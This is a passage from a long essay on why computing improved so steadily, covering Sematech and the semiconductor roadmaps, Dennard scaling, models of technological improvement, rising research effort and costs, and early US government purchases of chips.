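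Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the falling cost of switches to manufacturing experience, in line with Wright's law, rather than to a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) describes how Rhines plotted the cost of a switch against the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes through single transistors to chips, and got a straight line on logarithmic scales. His graph includes decades before Moore made his prediction. But like most evidence for Wright's law, it cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time, and a target could still have affected how fast firms built up production.

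The trend Moore described was already under way, so his law could only have added to it. Most plausibly, it helped suppliers time their investments and later encouraged chip makers to shorten each generation. Its effect is hard to isolate because Japanese competition arrived in the same years that it became an industry standard. According to Nordhaus, the cost of computing fell much faster from 1985 to 1995 than in the decade before, but either the standard or the competition would be expected to have that effect.

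### Rivalry without wide use

Fear of rivals, like a shared timetable, can arise without a general-purpose technology. DRAM makers behaved as they did because their chips were interchangeable, so customers would switch to whichever maker charged less. That would have been just as true if DRAM had been used in only one kind of machine.

Governments can also race each other without ordinary customers. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted aircraft speed records since the Wright brothers and found that the curve would reach orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon twelve years later. Kelly presents this as a trend that gave a better forecast than the experts did, but heavy spending on rockets by two rival governments would explain the result as well. This is also only one forecast, and people remember it because it came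 true.

Rivalry cannot pay for research and factories. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion, and put the whole industry's spending at $20–30 billion. A single factory could cost more than $2.5 billion. DRAM prices had just fallen by 80 per cent in a year, but manufacturers kept their factories running and sold the chips for whatever they could get, as they had in earlier slumps, because they expected buyers to find uses for the extra memory. Moore said buyers always had so far, since the memory in everything kept growing.

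Denning and Lewis also point out that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, so manufacturers can afford to continue only if their market also grows exponentially. A fiercely competitive industry with a fixed number of customers could adopt Moore's timetable, but after a few generations the factories would cost more than those customers could pay for. Wide use was one way to avoid this, though a few customers whose budgets kept growing would also have been enough.

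## Shared research and industry roadmaps

Naik thought that computing's wide usefulness gave organisations a reason to pool resources. American chip makers began pooling some in the 1980s, when the number of components on a chip had already been doubling for twenty years. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to pay for research at universities. Its first members included IBM, Intel, Motorola and Hewlett-Packard. Members supplied most of the money, a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and could hire the graduates it helped to train.

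Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was much larger. Fourteen American firms formed this research consortium in 1987 with a budget of about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid just under half. A 1984 law had partly exempted such consortia from the rules against collusion. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A firm with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2 per cent, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Executives at smaller companies said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at Sematech's laboratory in Texas.

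To keep other firms from free-riding, Sematech at first required toolmakers to wait a year before selling non-members any machine developed with its help. Toolmakers and non-members objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in 1991, though members could still get new machines six to nine months early. That year it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with toolmakers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech was handing out grants to equipment companies instead of developing better ways to make chips.

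### Who paid

All of Sematech's members made chips, and several also built products that used them. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and NCR sold computers, AT&T sold telephone equipment, and Rockwell sold aircraft electronics. Other members included Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices. No banks, airlines or hospitals belonged, although they also stood to gain from better computers.

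Firms that used their own chips may have gained the most. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* describes John Horrigan's study of how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. The announcements strongly raised the share prices of members that built computers and other systems, but had little effect on those of members that mainly sold chips. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members benefited. This fits Naik's idea that the benefits of better chips spread well beyond the chip makers, but most of those who benefited paid no dues to Sematech.

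The usual explanation for Sematech is competition from Japan. Flamm (2009) recounts in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that Japan's government and chip makers had run joint research projects in the late 1970s, and that most observers thought these had greatly improved Japanese manufacturing. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that American chip makers were losing ground and called this a national security issue. Sematech admitted only American-owned companies, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese chip maker that had a factory in the United States.

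Computer users had no obvious reason to keep Japanese firms out of Sematech, since they would benefit from better chips whoever made them. The rule makes more sense as a way to help American chip makers beat their rivals. Japan's chip makers later copied Sematech with their own consortium, Selete, whose only foreign member was Samsung. Each country was therefore responding to the other's success, and could have done the same over a technology with only one use.

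Wide use may still have helped indirectly, because the government was more likely to treat chips as strategic when so many other industries needed them, although military needs alone might have been enough. Buyers of every kind also helped fund Sematech through the price of chips, since its members' dues were a share of their sales. But Sematech's budget was small compared with what companies spent separately. The 71 firms that Irwin and Klenow studied spent $3.2 billion on research and development in 1991, about sixteen times Sematech's usual budget, and that figure leaves out IBM and Motorola. If wide use funded progress in chips, it did so mainly through ordinary sales.

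### What Sematech changed

Irwin and Klenow wanted to know whether Sematech led its members to do more research or to avoid repeating one another's work. If fourteen firms would each spend $1 million testing the same new machine, they can learn just as much and spend $13 million less in total by testing it once and sharing the results. But if the consortium commits its members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, total spending should rise.

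They used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's members, to compare members' research and development spending as a percentage of sales with that of non-members. They allowed for each firm's age, its usual level of spending, its spending the year before and changes that affected the whole industry. Membership appeared to lower research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. At 1991 sales, this was a saving of about $300 million a year for the members in the sample, which spent $2.2 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

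The $300 million figure is doubtful. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on two sets of estimates. One estimate, printed as a fall of about 1 percentage point, was actually about one-hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but their own estimates had wide margins of error and changed with the choice of firms and method. They concluded only that Sematech had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

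Sharing research can also increase total spending. Suppose that two firms must each spend 60 on the same preliminary research before they can develop different products. Development costs each firm another 30 and each product will earn 80, so neither firm goes ahead. If they split the preliminary research, each spends 30 on it and 30 on development, and makes a profit of 20. Sharing therefore raises their total spending on research and development from zero to 120. For this reason, a fall in members' spending would suggest that Sematech had cut duplication, but a rise would not show that it had failed to do so.

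Neither study shows whether Sematech made chips improve faster. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on output per worker, but output per worker varied too much from year to year for them to find one. The members evidently thought Sematech was worth the money, since they kept it going after the federal subsidy ended in 1996 and paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence of Sematech's value. It is good evidence that the members profited, though they may have done so just by saving money on tests.

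Sematech may also have encouraged cooperation outside its own projects. *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019) examined alliances between semiconductor firms, such as joint ventures and agreements to share patents, using statistical models that allow for the tendency of well-connected firms to attract more partners. Among 283 organisations studied for 1987–1990, it estimated that Sematech members had about three to four times the odds of forming an alliance, other things being equal. Among 451 organisations followed from 1991 to 1999, members attracted more alliances than other firms until 1993, but not afterwards.

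Whetsell and colleagues call a negative effect in 1995–1997 significant, but a result that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. They claim only an association between membership and alliances. The founding members included many of the country's most important chip makers, which would have been attractive partners even without membership. The number of alliances is also a poor measure of how fast the members' chips improved.

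### How the industry drew up its roadmaps

Sematech probably influenced the timing of progress more through the roadmaps it helped to organise. Garcia (1997) explains in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* that a roadmap sets out an industry's targets, the different technologies that might meet them, and a common path for research. Chip makers and their suppliers also looked for "showstoppers", problems that would delay a whole generation of chips unless solved, so that companies and universities could work on these first.

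A group of mostly Sematech staff, led by Bill Howard of Motorola, drew up the first national roadmap in 1992. In the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), William Spencer, Sematech's former head, says the industry introduced each generation of chips sooner instead of skipping one. New editions of the roadmap followed in 1994 and 1997. The conference paper *National technology roadmaps* describes the result as the work of hundreds of scientists and engineers from industry, universities and government. From the late 1990s, industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans to produce the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which looked fifteen years ahead. In some of its tables, red marked targets that nobody yet knew how to reach in a factory.

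The firms that wanted a common timetable depended on other companies to keep to it. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Lécuyer argues that Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps because Intel needed other firms to develop better materials and equipment. Computer users did not have to take part, as long as they bought enough chips to make the suppliers' investments worthwhile.

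### From three years to two

In 1992 Sematech adopted a plan to shorten the interval between chip generations from three years to two, and the interval shortened soon afterwards. This is the strongest evidence that shared planning changed the pace of progress, although several other things changed at the same time.

Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, calculated how much difference a shorter interval should make to costs. Each generation halves the area of a component. Suppose that the new chip also has four times as many components, and that a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before. The chip is then twice as large and costs twice as much, so the cost of each component halves. Better design can save more space. If it multiplies the chip's area by a further factor *K*, each generation multiplies the cost of a component by

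2*K* / 4 = *K* / 2

The yearly fall in cost depends on *K* and on the time between generations.

| How much space better design saves | Yearly fall in cost, three-year generations | Yearly fall in cost, two-year generations |
|---|---|---|
| None (*K* = 1) | 21% | 29% |
| As much as in past memory chips (*K* = 0.7) | 30% | 41% |
| Enough to keep chips the same size (*K* = 0.5) | 37% | 50% |

The middle row matches the roughly 30 per cent yearly fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995, although Flamm had chosen *K* to fit the size of DRAM chips in that period. Moving to two-year generations should have sped up the fall to about 41 per cent a year. But DRAM prices fell by 64 per cent a year from late 1995 to late 1998, compared with 12 per cent a year in the preceding four and a half years. Flamm attributed the rest of the fall to causes that would probably fade, such as swings in demand and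 stronger competition, and expected prices to fall more slowly afterwards.

Flamm later made a similar estimate for microprocessors. Cheaper manufacturing accounted for about half of the fall in their quality-adjusted prices in the late 1990s, and the shorter interval accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half, or roughly 8 to 17 per cent of the whole fall. This is probably an underestimate, because smaller transistors also made processors faster, which Flamm counted separately. But even if the roadmap were entirely responsible for the shorter interval, it would explain only a modest part of the fall in microprocessor prices.

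Prices of simpler products also began to fall faster, which suggests another cause. Thyristors and rectifiers, which control electric power, do not need the finest lines that manufacturers can print. Flamm's figures show that their quality-adjusted prices fell by about 1 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 13 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. A faster timetable for the most advanced chips can't easily explain this change, but weak demand or stronger competition across the industry could.

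The published roadmaps also lagged behind the move from three years between chip generations to two. The 1994 edition still assumed three years, but the generation with features of about 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre) arrived a year ahead of schedule. The roadmap did not adopt the two-year interval until 1997. The 1999 edition scheduled a return to three years, but chip makers introduced the following generation after two. Later editions postponed the return, and Flamm reported in 2009 that firms had so far kept to the faster pace.

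Chip makers ignored the roadmap when it allowed them more time, even though they might all have earned more at a slower pace. This suggests that they cared more about keeping up with rivals than about following the roadmap. Jorgenson (2001) credited stronger competition for the shift to two-year generations and warned that the faster fall in prices might be temporary. South Korean companies were major producers by then, and Taiwanese companies were growing quickly. Moore also pointed to competition, recalling that firms tried to get slightly ahead of one another.

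Competition explains why each firm wanted to move sooner, but not how its suppliers were ready in time. Flamm thinks the roadmap helped suppliers prepare, partly because a public target from a large group of chip makers persuaded them that the pace would increase. Flamm conceded in 2004 that it might be impossible to separate the effect of announcing the target from the effect of the planning. Flamm is not a neutral observer, having helped as a government official to devise the policy of opening Sematech to foreign companies.

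Foreign companies could read the roadmap, and many bought from the same toolmakers, so researchers have no comparable group of firms that went without it. The most likely explanation is that competition pushed firms to shorten the interval between generations, and shared planning helped their suppliers keep up. The roadmap was not very reliable for forecasting in these years. Anyone who relied on the 1994 or 1999 edition would have expected the next generation a year later than it arrived.

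### The clock speeds that never came

The international roadmap's forecasts of clock speed were much too high. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest clocks on high-performance chips would rise from about 1.7 gigahertz (billion steps a second) that year to 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and 11.5 in 2010. Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz processor by the end of 2004, but its desktop processors still ran at less than 4 gigahertz in 2010. Processors had started to use too much power and give off too much heat, so manufacturers put several slower processors on each chip instead.

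Clock speeds stalled even though demand for computing had not collapsed and the same companies were still planning together through the same roadmap. They continued to fit more components on a chip, but a shared target could not remove the limit on heat. The projections for clock speed were also weaker targets than the dates for new equipment, because a chip designer could raise performance another way without leaving a supplier with unsold machines.

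A shared target can also lead an industry to neglect other possibilities. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, argue that roadmaps in the field assume the conditions behind Moore's law and focus on preserving them. They think this discourages engineers from considering whole computers, including the software and the connections between chips. This is plausible, but they do not identify a better technology that the industry would have built without Moore's law. The switch to several processors on a chip also shows that companies could change direction when they had to.

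### Three chip makers and one toolmaker

By 2012 the most expensive part of the timetable depended heavily on ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits. It was developing the extreme ultraviolet machines that chip makers had once expected to use in 2004. That year Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC agreed to buy 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.85 billion. They also promised ASML about €1.38 billion for research over five years, with €829 million coming from Intel and €276 million from each of the other two.

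The research money came to roughly €276 million a year. This was more than Sematech's original budget in nominal terms, but it came from three companies, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, rather than from fourteen companies and a government. Each of the three had enough to gain from better machines to justify a large payment. ASML could still sell the new machines to firms that had paid nothing, but the three companies would receive part of the profit on those sales as shareholders. Their shares therefore gave them some protection against free-riding, which Sematech's members did not get from their dues.

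Even with this money, manufacturers did not begin using the new extreme ultraviolet machines for large-scale chip production until around 2019. Intel, which had promised the most, did not use them in volume until 2023. The investment may well have prevented a longer delay, but it did not put the technology back on its original schedule.

Wide demand for phones and computers helped these companies afford the investment. But they pooled the money because they all needed machines from the same supplier. Three large firms in a narrower industry could have made a similar arrangement if they had depended on one toolmaker and expected large enough sales.

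Chip makers also shared research with one another, often with public money. Flamm describes how IBM invited firms such as Samsung, Toshiba and Sony to send engineers to its laboratories in New York, with help from the state government. In Belgium, the regional government of Flanders founded the research centre IMEC in 1984, hoping to create a local chip industry, and provided most of its subsidies. IMEC's budget in 2005 was about $280 million, roughly twice Sematech's. More than twenty years after IMEC was founded, Belgium still had no major chip factory, though chip makers from around the world were paying for research there. The governments mostly wanted to attract jobs and companies, and they could have done that by supporting research into a product with only one use.

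### Roadmaps in narrower industries

If pooling depends on wide usefulness, industries with narrower products should rarely draw up shared roadmaps. Flamm wrote in 2009 that chipmaking was the only global high-technology industry in which all the major producers jointly planned the direction and pace of new manufacturing methods. This partly supports Naik. But chipmaking also needs an unusually large number of specialised tools and materials to improve together every few years, which gives firms a reason to coordinate however many uses their product has.

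In 2010 a group of European solar panel manufacturers published the first International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaic, which set out expected improvements in materials, cells and production. Its format resembled the chip industry's roadmap, but it relied more on participants' estimates of future trends than on fixed dates for a whole new generation of equipment. American aluminium producers had also worked with the Department of Energy on a technology roadmap in 1997, although aluminium was getting cheaper only very slowly.

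An industry can plan together without a general-purpose technology, as the solar industry did, and without rapid progress, as the aluminium industry did. Neither example shows how much a roadmap speeds up progress. Solar panels had already been getting cheaper for about half a century when their makers published one.

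## Physical scaling and the rising cost of progress

Chip makers could repeat one change, shrinking the transistor, every few years for a large gain. A roadmap did little for aluminium makers, who had no such change to repeat. The rival explanation from engineering is that shrinking transistors improved so many things at once that computing would have progressed quickly and predictably whoever the buyers were.

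### What one shrink achieved

Under Dennard scaling, engineers reduce a transistor's length, width, insulating-layer thickness and voltage by the same factor. If that factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about twice as many fit on a chip. Each also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock can run about 1.43 times as fast.

The energy needed for each switch is proportional to

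*C* × *V*²

where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the electric charge that the transistor stores per volt. Both fall to 0.7 of their old values, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34. The transistor uses this smaller amount 1.43 times as often, which brings its power to 0.49 of the old level. Since its area has also fallen to 0.49, the power per unit of area stays the same.

After one shrink, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, runs 1.43 times as fast and gives off no more heat. After five shrinks, it has about 35 times as many transistors and runs six times as fast. *Nanoelectronics* (2012) adds that transistors shrunk this way are no less reliable.

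Physical scaling benefited both manufacturers and customers. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* points out that fitting more chips on each wafer mainly helped manufacturers, while lower power use or higher speed mainly helped customers. A manufacturer could therefore charge more for a new processor that cost less to make.

Dennard's rule gives the gain from making transistors smaller, but not how long each reduction takes. Physics can explain why cost, speed and energy use improved together, but the pace also depended on how soon engineers could manufacture each smaller transistor.

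### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage controlling it passes a threshold. To keep switching quickly at a lower operating voltage, it needs a lower threshold too. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and in a typical transistor this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold is lowered. The leakage hardly mattered when thresholds were high, but by the mid-2000s it wasted so much power that engineers could no longer lower the voltage at the old rate. Insulating layers had also become so thin that electrons were passing straight through them.

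The table shows the effects of shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its length and raising the clock speed as before, with and without lowering the voltage. It leaves out leakage current, which makes the constant-voltage case worse.

| Compared with the old chip | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 |
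| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 |

If the voltage is fixed, each shrink in transistor size doubles the heat per square millimetre of chip. If the clock speed is also fixed, the heat still rises by 43 per cent.

Engineers found ways to keep shrinking transistors. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) mentions transistors with a control electrode on three sides, which reduce leakage. But shrinking them no longer improved everything at once. Clock speeds stalled even though people still wanted faster computers, as the physical explanation predicts. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, so the end of Dennard scaling can't explain the whole history of Moore's law.

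### Technologies whose parts depend on one another

Some researchers have tried to derive a technology's rate of improvement from its design. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. An engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version of it. This also changes the costs of the components that depend on it, and the engineer keeps the new version only if the combined cost of these components and the new version is lower than before.

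Suppose the model has a single component whose cost starts at 1, and each new version has a random cost between 0 and 1. An attempt succeeds if the new version costs less than the current one. When the cost has fallen to 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success halves the cost on average, so the next success takes about twice as many attempts.

In the general version, the cost after many attempts is proportional to

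*m* to the power −1/(*γd*)

where *m* is the number of attempts, *d* is the number of components that each change affects, and *γ* is the difficulty of improving a single component. Take *γ* as 1. If each change affects only one component, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If it affects three, doubling the attempts cuts the cost by about 21 per cent, close to a common estimate for Wright's law. The total number of components makes no difference in the long run.

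To halve costs every two years, engineers must double their total number of attempts in that time if *d* is 1, and multiply it by eight if *d* is 3. Even with a simple design, they must therefore increase their effort rapidly to keep cutting costs at a constant percentage rate.

A technology's design also affects how steadily its cost falls. If several components are equally hard to improve, improvements to them come at different times and the total cost falls fairly smoothly. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually makes up most of the cost, and the total then hardly changes until a rare improvement lowers it sharply. McNerney and colleagues confirmed this with 50,000 simulated histories for each of three designs, but left tests on real technologies for later work.

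It is not obvious which kind of design a chip resembles, since its parts are much alike but the steps in making it depend closely on one another. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, found that electronic components often improve in jumps. They tracked the best values on sale for 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million product records from two distributors. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best value improved by more than about 26 per cent. Of these advances, 78 per cent lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79 per cent of the improvement on average. That figure is bound to be high, since they chose periods that began with a large gain.

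M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast advances in 204 measures. Forecasts that included information about product range and competition between manufacturers were no better than forecasts based on past advances alone. This is only weak evidence that demand is unimportant, because they had no data on how many components customers bought or what they paid.

### Why some technologies gain more from a change in size

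Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, extended this approach to performance over time. Inventors in their model combine existing ideas into new ones, which then become available for further combinations. If each idea takes part in one attempt a year and a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool grows by an eighth each year, because each attempt uses two ideas. A technology's yearly rate of improvement is then

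*K* × *A* / *d*

where *K* is the growth rate of the pool, *d* measures how much the components depend on one another, and *A* measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size.

For computing, *A* is about 3. Shrinking every feature on a chip by 10 per cent fits more transistors into each unit of area and makes each one faster, so computations per second in a given volume rise by about 37 per cent. For a blast furnace, *A* is about 1, because capacity grows with the furnace's volume and cost grows with its surface area. A furnace 10 per cent larger in every dimension produces about 10 per cent more per dollar. This agrees with a 1974 finding that doubling a furnace's capacity raised its cost by about 60 per cent.

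Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and Basnet and Magee estimate that *A* is at least three times as large for chips. Differences in *d* would then have to account for the remaining factor of about two. They accept that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test and suggest using at least ten.

Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the other half of the formula more thoroughly in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*. They searched the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 technologies for six words, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", that often appear where an inventor describes one part interfering with another. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, which would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries, but word use accounted for only about 31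 per cent of the variation in improvement rates. Word counts are also a rough measure, and they had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents contained so many chemical formulas.

One plausible reason to expect chips to do well is that their parts mostly pass signals at very low power, which makes it easier to change one part without upsetting the others. The parts of an engine pass large amounts of power to one another, so engineers must match them closely and deal with side effects such as waste heat. Rising heat in chips later weakened this advantage.

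Wide use plays no direct part in either model. In Basnet and Magee's model, all technologies draw on the same pool of ideas, and they cite an earlier study that found no link between how many patents a technology has and how fast it improves. But the pool grows exponentially only because inventors attempt more combinations each year. Basnet and Magee call this assumption critical and cite growth in patents, research spending and engineering graduates as evidence for it. They therefore assume the growing effort that Naik tries to explain.

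The model may explain why Farmer and Lafond found that costs were more volatile for technologies that improved faster. In the model, *A* / *d* multiplies random variation in the supply of ideas just as it multiplies the average rate, so volatility should rise in proportion to speed. That would make transistors no steadier than other technologies relative to their speed, but in Farmer and Lafond's records they were steadier than most.

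### Improvement before there are customers

Some technologies have improved quickly without any customers. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially. Deliberate research produced these improvements through new materials, new processes and smaller features.

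Jeffrey Funk, who studies the economics of new technologies, wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that smaller features produced most of the gains in two kinds of experimental circuit, superconducting switches and a type of memory called resistive RAM. He wrote that new materials did more than smaller features to improve organic transistors, several kinds of solar cell and quantum computers.

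This is a problem for a strict version of Wright's law, since none of these technologies had any production to learn from. It also shows that the benefits of miniaturisation do not require a market of any size. But Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their cases can't show how often technologies improve without production. Somebody also had to pay for the research, and laboratory work costs far less than mass production. Funk found none of these technologies among the businesses of 143 start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each.

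### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated how much research effort went into keeping Moore's law going. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have employed. By this measure, research effort rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

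Their calculation uses the identity

rate of improvement = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That is growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 per cent with annual compounding. If research effort in 1971 is set at 1 unit, that unit produced 35 percentage points of growth. In 2014 the same growth took 18 units, so each produced about 1.9 points. Research productivity had fallen by an average of 6.8 per cent a year.

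The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as semiconductor research. Counting each firm's research spending in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors gives an eightfold fall, and a broader measure gives a 26-fold fall. The figure for Intel alone is 347-fold, but that is misleading because Intel was a new company in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. The estimates would be too high if the early records missed a larger share of research than the later ones did. Bloom and colleagues included firms that have since disappeared to limit this error.

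The estimated fall in research productivity also depends on the assumption that transistor counts doubled steadily, and Tuomi found that counts on Intel's processors had grown unevenly. But even if the growth rate had been twice as high in 1971 as in 2014, or half as high, productivity would still have fallen at least ninefold on the main measure.

"Productivity" here means percentage growth per researcher. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose about 165,000-fold. Each doubling took more work than the last, even though chip researchers did not become less capable.

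A rough calculation shows how much the extra effort mattered. Suppose research productivity fell by about 13 per cent with each doubling because engineers had already made the easier improvements. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have improved about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. Physics would still have allowed large gains, but a forecaster who expected the early pace to continue would have been badly wrong.

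For the pace to stay constant, effort had to grow about as fast as productivity fell. This could happen if chip makers treated Moore's law as a deadline and had enough money to hire the engineers they needed to meet it.

### The cost of a factory

Progress in chips required spending on manufacturing tools as well as research. Ward, Schmucker and colleagues (2020) say in *Atomic Precision Advanced Manufacturing for Digital Electronics* that the cost of developing and producing each new generation of chipmaking tools has risen exponentially. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, they can build experimental devices with atomic precision because their method doesn't have to work in mass production. Engineers could therefore make smaller devices than manufacturers could afford to sell.

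Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which seems too fast for recent decades. At that rate, a factory that cost $2.5 billion in 1997 would have cost about $57 billion by 2015. Samsung was then planning one for about $14 billion, which implies that the cost doubled roughly every seven years, although the factories may have differed in capacity.

Chips can get cheaper even as the factories that make them get more expensive. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* reproduces estimates for chip generations from 90 nanometres (mass-produced from 2004) to 5 nanometres (from 2020). The investment needed to process one wafer a year rose from $4,649 to $16,746, but the price of a chip with a fixed number of transistors fell from $2,433 to $238 because many more such chips fitted on each wafer. Most of that fall came early, and the price rose by $5 between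 the last two generations.

The larger problem was how much a firm had to sell to cover the cost of a factory. Spread over five years, a $2.5 billion factory costs $500 million a year and a $14 billion factory costs $2.8 billion a year, before wages, materials and interest. A product that brought in $2 billion a year might have paid for the first factory but not the second.

### A large market or a general one

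Computing's reliable progress needed both physical scaling and a growing market. Shrinking transistors allowed a long series of improvements, each with an unusually large benefit, and revenue from the growing market paid for the increasing work each one took.

The market had to grow quickly. If chip makers spend a constant share of their revenue on research, research effort can grow by 6.8 per cent a year only if revenue grows that much faster than researchers' pay, or about 15 per cent faster over two years. If the price of a transistor halves relative to pay in that time, customers must buy about 2.3 times as many transistors.

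Chips for very hot places, such as oil wells and jet engines, show what can happen without such a market. *Materials for High Temperature Digital Electronics* (2024) reports that their features are often many times larger than those on ordinary silicon chips. It attributes the gap to silicon's widespread use, which brought the high volumes needed to pay for shrinking. High-temperature chips also use materials that are harder to work with, so low sales may explain only part of the gap. Their market is both narrow and small, so this example can't separate the effect of having few uses from the effect of low sales.

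A dollar of revenue pays for the same amount of research whether it comes from one large industry or from twenty. Bloom and colleagues also studied maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, which are much narrower technologies than computing. They found that the productivity of research into raising yields fell by about 5 per cent a year, and that growing research effort made up for the decline. A narrow technology can evidently attract increasing research effort for decades.

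Chip makers could also sell repeatedly to the same people. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, the personal computer was their most important product, and new software often ran well only on a new machine. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* describes customers being "force marched into the future" by this cycle. But people bought personal computers because one machine could do many jobs. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) points out that a faster processor speeds up spreadsheets, word processors, databases and web browsers. Buyers with different needs therefore paid for the same research.

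Computing's wide usefulness probably mattered most in prolonging the market's growth, because new uses could take over as sales of older products levelled off. Funk lists products that cheaper chips made possible, including minicomputers in the 1960s, calculators and personal computers in the 1970s, mobile phones in the 1980s, digital cameras in the 1990s and smartphones in the 2000s.

Funk's examples also show rapid improvement leading to wide use. Apple could not have opened its app store until flash memory was cheap enough for a phone to hold many apps. Computing may therefore have become widely useful partly because transistors were well suited to shrinking. A technology with as many possible uses but less to gain from each improvement might never have become cheap enough to reach most of them.

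## Historical accident, and comparisons with steam, electricity and Soviet computing

Even if computing needed both shrinkable transistors and a growing market, it may have been lucky to get them when it did. Naik did not say what would count as a "lucky historical accident". The idea can be tested if it means an event that did not result from computing's usefulness, and without which progress would have been slower or less regular. An arms race that happened to create customers for chips would qualify, but a bank's decision to buy a computer would not, however much chip makers gained from it, because the bank bought the computer for its usefulness.

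An accident can change when a trend starts without changing its pace. Suppose chip complexity doubles every two years and that, without some lucky event, the first chip would have appeared four years later. In any given year, chips would then have been a quarter as complex as they were, but their complexity would still have doubled every two years and been just as predictable. An accident can therefore explain why progress was regular only if it affected the pace for decades.

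### Military and space orders

In 1962 the US government bought every chip that American companies sold. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) shows how the government's share of purchases fell as other customers arrived. The figures up to 1964 are estimates.

| Year | Sales to the US government ($ million) | Sales to all other customers ($ million) | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
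| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Two government decisions moved chips into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile's guidance system. History of Computer Communications, an online history, calls government support "essential to market lift-off". Private buyers were more cautious. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, decided not to use chips in its new 360 series of computers.

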